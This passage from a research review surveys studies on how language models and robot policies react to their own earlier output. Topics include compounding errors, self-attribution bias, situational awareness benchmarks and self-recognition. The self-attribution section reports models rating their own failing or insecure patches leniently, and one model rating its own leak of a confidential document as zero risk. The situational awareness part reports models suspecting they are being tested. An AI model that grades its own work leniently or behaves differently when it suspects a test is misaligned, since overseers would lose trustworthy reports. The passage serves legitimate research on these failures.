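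Ortega and colleagues show that the mistake can persist even as evidence comes in. They ran an imitating model three times for 20 rounds on a five-machine gambling problem like the one from Vuorio and colleagues. When the model treated its own choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same machine 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it was playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

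Text has the same structure, because people usually know things that their words don't fully reveal. Someone who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably read the menu, so the sentence is good evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine an ordering system that makes up this sentence, accepts a customer's correction, and then repeats the claim when the customer asks again. The system can treat its own earlier sentence as evidence, as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

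The mistake depends on something hidden from the model. In the running sum, the model can see all the words and their numbers, but not how careful the writer is. In ordinary text, a column of sums with several mistakes probably comes from a careless person, who will probably make more.

Suppose 95% of writers make an error in 1% of their sums, and the other 5% are careless and make one in half of theirs. Before seeing any sums, a good predictor assigns a 3.5% probability to an error. After one wrong sum, the probability that the writer is careless rises from 5% to 72%, and the probability of an error in the next sum rises to 37%. This inference is correct when somebody else wrote the sum, but a model that applies it to its own mistake will start to write like a careless person.

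Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar, comparing the effect to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. On this view, it isn't surprising that larger models still self-condition, because they are better at predicting the most likely continuation, and after many mistakes that continuation contains another mistake.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how much a single word in a model's previous answer can change its next one. Each test asks two yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong set the model's first answer to either "yes" or "no" and measured how the odds of a "yes" to the second question changed. The two conversations differ only in that token, so nothing else can cause the change.

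Across 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of questions, Armstrong traced most of the effect to one direction in each model's internal state, meaning one pattern across the numbers that the network passes from layer to layer. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-trained models left at least 75%.

The shift isn't necessarily a fault, because in the main version of the test the model plays a randomly chosen adult answering a survey, and one of that person's answers is evidence about the next. The experiment shows very precisely that a model's own answer influences what follows, but not how often that influence is a mistake. Armstrong also switched off thinking in the Qwen3 models that offer it, which may make a large difference.

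### Why thinking might help

A model with thinking enabled writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, the software then deleted that reasoning from the history. Qwen3 models used in this way did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues propose two reasons. First, these models learned to think through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and may weaken the tendency to continue whatever text came before. Second, a model starts each turn without its earlier reasoning. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found no references to the earlier answers. The models presumably added up all the words again, which a thinking model can feasibly do. DeepSeek-R1, for example, could add up more than 100 words in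 a single turn.

If so, the models avoided the fault by ignoring their own past text. Another experiment supports this explanation: Gemma3 12B, which doesn't have this kind of thinking, kept going longer when the researchers let it see only its most recent turns. This remedy suits the running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. It would fail in a task where something from the first turn matters at the end.

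Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to reason step by step in writing. These models lacked the special training, and their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so either difference could explain the result. Telling them to check their previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first reason in *Pigeonholing*. They trained small open models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training alone did not solve the problem of wrong answers in the conversation. Adding artificial mistakes to the training conversations made performance with such errors present 43–60% better than ordinary training did.

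Rewarding correct answers is therefore probably not enough, and the model also needs practice in conversations that already contain errors. This agrees with the covariate-shift account of the earlier cases, in which a driving planner stopped being harmed by its own speed once it had learned by driving. Ortega and colleagues reach a related conclusion through causal reasoning. They argue that recordings alone can't generally replace their training method, which resembles DAgger.

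### Reasoning models with a wrong solution in view

Ignoring old answers is harder when the task requires the model to read them. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a problem and an incorrect solution, and told them to check the solution before writing a new one. The incorrect solutions came from a shared pool that three strong open models produced for each task.

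Averaged over four sets of competition mathematics problems, 60 problems in all, the results were:

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% |

Thinking protected the Qwen3 models from a list of wrong totals but not from a wrong solution that they had to examine. This favours the second of Sinha and colleagues' reasons, because thinking seems to protect a model mainly when it can work without referring to earlier text. The two strongest models lost only two or three points, although they had less room to fall because they solved most of the problems anyway.

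Cheng and colleagues found that the models reused parts of the method in the wrong solutions as well as the final answer. They used the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Any answer can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the researchers counted how many changes would turn one tree into another. Models that had seen a wrong solution produced trees closer to that solution's tree than they did without seeing it.

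Telling the model outright that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. GPT-OSS-20B still did badly on problems where it had first identified the solution as incorrect, so a model can apparently detect an error and still be influenced by it. The Nemotron models largely recovered in those cases.

Most of these solutions came from other models, so the results show what happens when errors are present, whoever made them. In one experiment, though, GPT-OSS-20B solved a problem, received its own solution, and tried again over several rounds. Its accuracy gradually fell. When it instead solved each problem several times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily with the number of attempts.

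Nam and colleagues placed wrong answers in the user's message or in the model's earlier turns. They report losses of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding for strong models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. When a model always solved a mathematics problem correctly, the researchers used a random number from 0 to 100 as its supposed mistake, so even an answer the model was unlikely to produce itself could mislead it. The mathematics test had only 43 problems, so the exact loss there is uncertain.

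An error inside a model's current reasoning less often leads to a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model openly corrected the error in 26.9% of cases, reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45.3%, and carried it through to a wrong answer in 27.8%. A simpler method put the last figure at 43.0%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how the continuations are scored.

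### Removing past replies from real conversations

All these tests deliberately insert errors, so they don't measure how much harm a model's ordinary replies do. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds and removed different parts of the history before asking a model to continue. They tested GPT-5.2 and three smaller reasoning models, and used GPT-5 to judge which of two replies was better.

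Replacing each past reply with a one-sentence summary worked about as well as keeping the full text, and often better. Removing the replies altogether lowered quality modestly, and removing the user's earlier messages as well did clear harm. Much of the history was dispensable partly because 36.4% of the later requests, such as new questions on loosely related subjects, could stand alone.

However, the past replies in the main test came from the original logs, so other models had written most or all of them. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with each model's own replies. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers when they had those replies in context, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them.

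The researchers also looked for what they call context pollution, where something from an earlier reply wrongly reappears in a later one. In one conversation, the user asked for code using the UMAP method and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model carried over a setting from UMAP, which caused a bug. A second model annotated the replies and found pollution in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and in 39.3% of the conversations.

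To check whether length caused the pollution, Huang and colleagues took 96 polluted cases, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new replies. The pollution disappeared in all 96, which shows that a long history alone doesn't produce these errors. But that result was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over a setting from a reply that is no longer in its context. The test also doesn't show whether the new replies were better overall.

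Math problems give a firmer measure because their answers are either right or wrong. Huang and colleagues used 103 word problems whose details appear over several turns. Models do worse on these than when they get the whole problem at once, partly because they guess at missing details and then keep their guesses. Removing the models' past replies recovered some of the lost accuracy.

### Changing one reply at a time

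*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to six kinds of task and five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. This time the history consisted of the model's own replies. The researchers first recorded a conversation in which the user revealed the task piece by piece. They then replayed the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", and had the model write a new final answer.

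Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small average hides large effects in both directions:

| Group | Change in score after removing the replies |
|---|---|
| Calling software functions, all models | +0.223 |
| Querying databases, all models | +0.036 |
| Writing code, all models | −0.133 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, all tasks | −0.149 |

On tasks graded pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 69% to 75%. A model writing code probably needs to see its earlier code to extend it, but it may do better without seeing a function call it made before all the details were known.

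In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The score rose by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the single word, so length did not explain the increase.

Next, they altered one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. After each change, the model rewrote all its later replies while the user's messages stayed the same. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one change improved the final score. Most changes made no difference, though, and how recent a reply was hardly predicted whether changing it would help.

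These figures probably overstate the harm that the original replies did. The researchers chose conversations that had already failed, so a pass-or-fail score could rise but not fall. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve, and the models' output varies somewhat between runs even at the most predictable setting. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most influential changes, 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Rerunning the failed conversations unchanged would show how many recover by chance.

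Another limitation of the replay is that the user can't react. A real user who received "Acknowledged" instead of an answer would have asked what was going on.

### An air traffic controller that answers "Roger"

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in the role of controller for a recorded flight over San Francisco Bay. Each model replied to the pilot's 36 transmissions in order. In one version, it was given its own earlier replies as the history. The other version used what the real controller had said, so the model's mistakes couldn't accumulate.

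The researchers also varied the instructions, from a one-line role to a long list of rules and examples. They scored each reply by how closely its wording followed the real controller's, from 0 to 1. With a sample conversation from another flight included in the prompt, the average scores were:

| Instructions | Model's own history | True history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.243 | 0.230 |
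| 3 | 0.243 | 0.224 |
| 4 | 0.216 | 0.238 |
| 5 (most scripted) | 0.159 | 0.224 |

The true history helped all nine models under the most scripted instructions but did not help under the lighter ones. The most scripted instructions made the models so cautious that they often replied with only "Roger", and each "Roger" in the history made another more likely. One model gave this reply three turns in a row and so failed to hand the pilot over to the next airport. When given the true history, it made the handoff correctly.

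This closely resembles copycat behaviour in robots, except that the model repeats a short, safe reply instead of a movement. It also shows that a model's own text isn't always harmful, since the loop started only when the instructions made an empty reply likely.

The true history could help both by removing the model's errors and by supplying facts the model couldn't have known, such as which frequency the controller had assigned. It brought no gain under the lighter instructions, which suggests that these facts alone helped little by this measure.

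A correct history also led models to invent information. The real controller often mentioned wind and air pressure, and models that saw this began to mention them too, with made-up values. A judge model's rating for freedom from invented information fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. As in the box game, the models were imitating someone who had information they lacked, in this case from instruments.

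### When a model's own text is useful

A model needs its earlier replies when the user refers to them, for instance by saying that the second of several references doesn't work. Correct replies also save effort. Cheng and colleagues found that correct solutions in the prompt generally improved performance, which makes it hard to train models not to continue their mistakes. They trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a solution incorrect. On one set of competition problems, accuracy with a wrong solution in the prompt rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, but the gains on the other three sets were between 2 and 7 points. The trained model also became worse at using correct solutions.

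In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem in 36.2% of cases without any record of the first, and in 57.2% with the first answer included. The first answer contained nothing that could help with the second problem, but the prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for the gain.

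The theoretical part of the same paper is more informative about long tasks. It analyses a system that checks each attempt at a step, keeps the first result that passes, and builds on it. Allowing more attempts makes the system less likely to get stuck, but doesn't make the accepted results more reliable. In the worst case, where no later step repairs an error, a 100-step task has a 95% chance of keeping only correct results only if at most about one accepted result in 2,000 is wrong.

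Predicting which replies to keep is also difficult. Huang and colleagues trained a program to decide, before each answer, whether GPT-5.2 should see its past replies. The program preserved over 99% of the performance with 87% of the tokens, but it could only weakly predict when the full history would produce the better answer.

### Agents that repeat failed actions

An agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results, depends on its own text more than a chat assistant does, because its history contains its plans, its notes and its account of what it has already tried.

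Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

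This is much weaker evidence than the running sum. The researchers looked for repeated mistakes in the annotations without changing the runs. An agent that lacks a needed skill would also fail repeatedly, whether or not its earlier failures influenced it. They also examined only failures, so the percentages don't show how often an agent makes a mistake and recovers.

Results for current reasoning models are better but mixed. The effect was small for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on competition mathematics. But GPT-5.2 carried unwanted material into about one reply in seven in ordinary conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 scored higher on average when Li and colleagues removed the models' earlier replies. An agent can't simply discard its history this way, because it may need to know which drawer it has searched or which file it has changed. Editing that history is also harder than editing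 a column of sums, because changing a past action means working out what would have happened as a result.

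## Whether a model that uses its own text knows the text is its own

Agents often check their own work, such as code they have just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that a model often rates the same work more favourably when it appears in the model's own part of the conversation than when it appears in the user's message.

A model might judge its own work leniently because it knows it wrote it, but it can also respond to its own text without knowing whose it is. Sinha and colleagues, for example, produced self-conditioning with artificial answers that the model had never written.

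### The same patch in two places

Khullar and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They give the number as ten but list eleven. In one task, a model wrote a patch, a change to existing code that should fix a reported bug. It then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale, in one of three arrangements:

- **Baseline.** A new conversation starts, and the user's message contains the patch.
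- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's last reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and the rating in a single reply.

The researchers ran each project's software tests to find out which patches worked. In the baseline, GPT-5 rated its own patches, and it gave a randomly chosen working patch a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% in the previous-turn arrangement and 89% in the same-turn arrangement, mainly because GPT-5 rated the failing patches higher than it had in the baseline.

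GPT-5 could evidently detect the failing patches, since it did so in the baseline. It had not simply overlooked the same bugs twice.

Placement alone doesn't explain the change either. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as if they were its own earlier replies, the figure stayed at 99%. Across other pairs of models, the bias was also strongest when the same model wrote and rated the patch.

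The same bias affected judgements of risk. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as its own. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

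The results were more mixed when the rating model had not written the text. Ratings still shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that the researchers had prepared. But when prepared essays on ethical questions appeared as the model's own, only three of ten models rated them more leniently, and the other seven were harsher.

### Telling the model who wrote it

If a model is lenient because it knows that it is the author, telling it so should have a similar effect. Khullar and colleagues left insecure patches in the user's message and said that the model had written them, said that another model had, or did not mention an author. Each model's average ratings under these three conditions were typically within half a point on a ten-point scale. Placing the model's own patch in its own turn had a much larger effect.

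Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that these labels do affect judges' ratings. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. They then rated the selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality. Because the models wrote no new text, they couldn't rely on writing style when judging.

The researchers paired selections that a judge model had already rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They then labelled each selection either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, whether or not the label was true, while those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5. The estimated effect of the label was 0.43 points.

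The two studies disagree less than they seem to. An effect of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, slightly more than the differences that Khullar and colleagues saw. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10, and it slightly lowered the score for feasibility. An effect of 0.2 could easily go unnoticed among differences of up to half a point.

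Telling a judge who wrote a text therefore seems to have a small effect that varies with the task. The effect also appears when the label is false, so the judges were responding to the label and not checking it against what they would have chosen. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that models linked positive words with their own names and companies, but that models given a false identity favored that identity instead.

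### What situational awareness means

Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, define a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like itself, and can recognise which of these stages it is in. This knowledge must also be self-locating, meaning that the model connects it to itself.

They illustrate the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt has lost his memory and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs a daily medicine. He knows the fact, but he won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

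*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that situational awareness comes in degrees, that researchers can test it through behaviour, and that it shouldn't be confused with awareness in the philosophical sense. A model could pass every behavioural test of situational awareness without having any experiences.

The best-known test is the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. The full test has over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, according to Inspect Evals' *SAD*, the guide to a public version. In one task, the model reads some text and must choose whether it most likely encountered the text in pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or deployment. In another, it must recognise its own writing.

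Most published scores for recent models come from SAD-mini, a shorter version with five multiple-choice tasks. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67% for the older Claude 3 Opus. These are averages, and scores can differ widely between tasks. When Inspect Evals ran the test, Claude 3 Opus scored 86% on facts about language models but only 47% on identifying the stage, where guessing would give 25%. SAD-mini also leaves out the self-recognition task, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can recognise its own text.

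*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted, based on studies from 2024 and 2025. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) rise with general knowledge, so the test may partly measure that knowledge instead of situational awareness. A model that recognises a public benchmark may only have memorised it.

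In a newer test, *SayDo* (2026), language models controlled robots. Among episodes in which the model returned its reasoning, that reasoning showed suspicion of a test in 14% of hazardous episodes and 10% of harmless ones. These figures may miss suspicion that the models didn't write down.

For a model that grades its own work, it helps to separate three abilities:

- **Responding to a self input.** The model's own text changes what it does next.
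- **Self-recognition.** The model can tell its own output from somebody else's.
- **Using authorship.** The model knows that it wrote something and acts on that knowledge, for instance by taking back a claim that it made.

Only the last of these comes close to self-locating knowledge.

### Recognising its own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could recognise their own summaries to some extent, and that models that were better at this preferred their own summaries more strongly. The paper uses "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text, and it notes that a model can prefer its own text without recognising it. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) tested a larger and more varied group of models and found that they had no general preference for their own answers.

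Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *Know Thyself?*. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones. For every text, each model then had to say whether it was the author. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the longer ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no".

When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. For the longer texts, almost 98% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning suggests they associated good writing with these well-known families. In one case, GPT-5, like the actor with the newspaper, did not connect a name it knew to itself, and ruled out GPT-5 as the author because it thought GPT-5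 had not been released yet.

A model can still respond differently to its own writing without being able to identify it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open models read answers that they and the other models had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model was most certain about the next token when reading its own answers.

This difference was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion, where it reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of about 0.69 nats.) It was also absent in a model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

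Part of the explanation is that a model's own text usually contains few surprises for it, so it can become more confident about the next token without identifying the author. The models have an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and artificially raising this signal made them less certain about the next one.

Some models also have an internal signal tied more directly to authorship. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an earlier study that found a direction in a small Llama model's internal state that made the model claim or deny having written a text. This shows that the model represents something relevant to such claims, but not that the claims are usually right.

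### Other reasons to prefer one's own answer

A model may score its own answers highly because they are good. Researchers therefore look at cases where a model chose its own answer over a better one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that even these cases can mislead, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to judge the solutions, and will then sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance.

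Their control replaces the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from a different model. For each question, they calculate

excess = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for another model's inferior answer).

If a judge votes for its own bad answers 40% of the time and for other models' bad answers 35% of the time, only 5 points can be self-preference. On a set of open-ended requests, the Qwen2.5 models gave these results:

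| Judge's size, in parameters | Votes for own inferior answer | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The larger judges chose their own bad answers less often, but more of those choices were specific to their own work. This fits the finding that larger models respond more strongly to their own text. Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to poor judgement on hard questions, although their abstract describes that figure differently.

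The remaining preference may come from style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the judge's training data both affect how strongly the judge prefers its own answers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* suggests that a model may treat a certain style as good, and so both write in it and reward it. Such a judge would prefer its own answers even if it could not recognize them as its own.

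When Chae and colleagues removed style by using lists of story elements, the judges' preference for their own selections largely disappeared. Before any labels were added, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 4.88 on average and the others 3.79, but almost every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the average preference was 0.003 points. The selections contained clues to their source, since a simple program could identify the model behind them 51% of the time. The judges apparently couldn't use those clues, or didn't favour their own selections when they could.

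Recent models still show this preference when they judge full answers to medical questions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. The gap was largest for the two GPT judges, whose answers ranked only second and fourth overall, so quality alone doesn't explain the result. A model could still favour its own answers because it has the same preferences when writing and judging.

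### Words inserted into a reply

A language model keeps no separate record of which text it wrote. Its internal state depends on the text in its context, whoever put it there. The model can detect text that someone else inserted only by working out whether it would have written those words itself.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models which word a sentence brought to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models usually called it an accident.

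Lindsey then took the pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" and added it to the model's state while the model was reading the sentence, before the forced reply. The model now often accepted the word as intended and even made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have this effect, so the model must have relied partly on its internal state from before the reply, not only on how odd the word looked afterwards.

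The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable, and sets out four criteria for introspection. A model's report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own written output. The model must also represent that it is in that state before reporting it. The experiments give only indirect evidence for this last criterion.

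Asvin G. and Lindsey found that reporting an insertion and responding to it use different mechanisms. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and describe it, but started its answer with "Haggis is". When asked, the model usually reported that somebody had started the answer for it. They then replaced the stored internal data for the question with data from the question "Describe haggis". The model stopped reporting an insertion, because the answer matched what it seemed to have planned.

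When the researchers transferred only the part of this change that involved surprise and uncertainty, the verdict stayed the same. Transferring the rest alone reversed it. So a model's greater confidence when reading its own text is not evidence that it can report who wrote the text.

Models' behaviour also shows that using their own text is separate from knowing the text is their own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual answer and whether it said, when asked, that somebody else had written the text.

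Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never made a false accusation about its own text. Stronger prompting raised the figure to 95% for insertions into its reasoning. In many cases, it did only one of the two things:

| Where the text was inserted | Reported it but went along with it | Did not report it but went back to its usual answer |
|---|---|---|
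| Start of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |

Whether the model went back to its usual answer depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted its preference, while whether it reported the insertion depended more on the text's style. A model that changes course may therefore just be returning to a strong preference, as a person might fix a typo without asking who made it.

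Results on longer records were uneven. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at telling its own coding sessions from other models' but close to chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a session as their own if it had succeeded. Software had left hidden formatting tags in some of GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue. Removing the tags changed how often the models claimed or rejected the messages.

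In a more controlled test, Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in fixed conversations. Several models could detect the replacements fairly well when asked, but when only told to continue, they almost never mentioned them. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

### Does relying on oneself require a concept of oneself?

The robot arm that Zhao and colleagues trained at one table height relied heavily on the position of its own gripper, but it didn't need to represent that position as its own. The policy would have learned the same rule if the position readings had come from a second arm that always moved in step with the first. So a model's use of a self-referential shortcut isn't evidence that it is self-aware.

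Some shortcuts suggest that a policy does not distinguish its own actions from an expert's. A driving policy that keeps braking because it has just braked treats its own action as if an expert had chosen it. If it could tell the two apart, it would have a reason not to rely on its own actions.

The argument for some kind of self-model is stronger for policies that learn by acting. To drive well in a simulator, a planner has to account for the fact that the pedals change its speed but not the traffic light. A policy that has learned which of its inputs it controls has one ingredient of a self-model, even if it has no general concept of itself. Asvin G. and Lindsey likewise call a model's implicit recognition of its own text one ingredient of situational awareness, because a model needs to know that its outputs become its inputs.

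Their evidence doesn't yet establish that the model knows the text is its own. They suggest that training may simply make a model more confident in its replies, which makes the replies less surprising to it, which makes it more confident still. This loop can occur even if the model doesn't distinguish what it controls from what it doesn't.

An experiment could test whether a model knows which text is its own, rather than only using it, by giving the model two running logs. One would show the model's own output as it writes. The other would replay the output of an identical model working on the same task, so that the logs matched in style, quality and predictability. Experimenters would tell the model to correct mistakes only in its own log, without telling it which log that was.

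A model that relied on familiar text would do no better than chance, but one that knew its outputs become its inputs could write something distinctive and see where it appeared. The researchers could run the same test on a robot by giving it a live and a recorded gripper reading and swapping them between trials.

The logs would also help explain self-attribution bias. The model could rate the work in both logs before and after finding out which was its own. If it favoured its own log only afterwards, knowledge of authorship would be the likely cause. If it rated both logs equally from the start, and higher than similar work in a user's message, the familiarity of the text and its position would be enough to explain the bias.

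## How to test a policy for reliance on itself

Researchers can test how heavily a policy relies on a self input whether or not the policy represents that input as describing itself. Showing that the input affects the policy's actions doesn't establish a self-referential shortcut, because many tasks require self inputs. No single experiment is conclusive, so the seven steps below go from quick checks on recordings to experiments on the working system.

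Two invented examples run through the steps:

- **A robot arm** moves a mug from a counter to a tray. It has an overhead camera, a wrist camera and readings of its joint angles. In most demonstrations, the arm started out turned towards the side where the mug stood.
- **A language model** approves or rejects expense claims, one per turn. A meal may cost at most $40, and each employee may claim at most two meals a day. Claims from the same trip arrive together, so the right decision is often the same as the last one.

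### Step 1: List every self input

The list of inputs to test should cover what actually reaches the network. Cui and colleagues tested two robot policies, NORA and MolmoAct, whose success rates stayed exactly the same when the reported gripper position was wrong. The software for both policies never passes that reading to the network, so the result doesn't show robustness. A reading can also contain more than its name suggests. In Zhao and colleagues' kitchen study, the "body" readings included the position of the robot's base in the room.

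The list should also include inputs that indirectly reveal the policy's own body or past actions. The mug robot's overhead camera shows the arm, the wrist camera's view depends on the joint angles, and two successive frames show how the robot is moving. The language model's history contains its past decisions, along with any notes or summaries it has written.

One way to find a leak is to train a small network to predict the self input from the other inputs. If it can predict the joint angles from the overhead image, removing the joint readings won't remove that information. This test shows only that the information is available, not that the policy uses it.

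### Step 2: Train a baseline on self inputs alone

For the mug robot, the baseline receives joint angles but no images. Suppose it starts moving towards the correct side in 95% of held-out demonstrations, where guessing would give 50%. Then the shortcut is available, and a good score on these recordings can't show that a policy uses images to locate the mug. The planner without sensors showed that nuScenes has the same problem. Neither result shows that a policy with cameras relies on the shortcut.

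A high score doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because in the middle of a smooth movement the arm's recent motion does determine much of what it should do next. It therefore helps to score the decision in doubt separately, which here is the side the arm first moves towards. A low overall success rate can also hide a shortcut, because a robot without cameras may choose the correct side every time and still never grasp a mug.

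The baseline must also have no access to the inputs it is supposed to lack. *Let It Be Simple* lists removing the wrist camera as a separate test, so the policy it tested without images may still have had that camera.

For the language model, the baseline can be a short program that repeats the correct decision for the previous claim. If 90% of claims have the same answer as the one before, the program scores 90%. Shuffling the claims lowers that score, which makes the test better.

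### Step 3: Compare open-loop with closed-loop scores

A policy that predicts recordings well but acts badly may be reacting to its own earlier mistakes. Many faults that have nothing to do with which inputs the policy relies on can produce the same gap. Cui and colleagues delayed a simulated robot's commands by 0.4 seconds, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97% to 1%. When they first connected X-VLA to their simulator, an error in converting its actions cut its success rate to between 1% and 57%, depending on the group of tasks.

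A gap can even appear because a policy lacks a self input, as happened in *Let It Be Simple* when the small policy had no body readings.

A more specific comparison lets the policy act but gives it the past a competent agent would have had. The language model can work through the same 100 claims twice, once with its own earlier decisions in the history and once with the correct ones. If it gets 80 right with its own history and 92 with the correct one, its past errors may explain the 12-claim difference. But the correct decisions could also have helped by showing how to apply the rules, so the difference doesn't prove that the model copies its earlier decisions.

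### Step 4: Measure action predictability

An action predictability ratio above 1 suggests copying, but a robot that is stuck or barely moving is also easy to predict. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing only the stretches in which both the policy and the expert are moving. The ratio isn't much use for the mug robot, whose suspected shortcut affects a single choice at the start.

For the language model, a simple version of the test counts how often each decision matches the one before. Suppose they match 60% of the time in the correct answers to the shuffled claims and 85% of the time in the model's answers. The model may be copying its earlier decisions, or it may just approve most claims. A model that approved 92% of claims at random would match its previous decision 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 85% of the time without using its history. Presenting each claim in a new conversation separates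 the two explanations. If the model still approves 92% of them, its history isn't the cause.

### What probes and attention maps leave open

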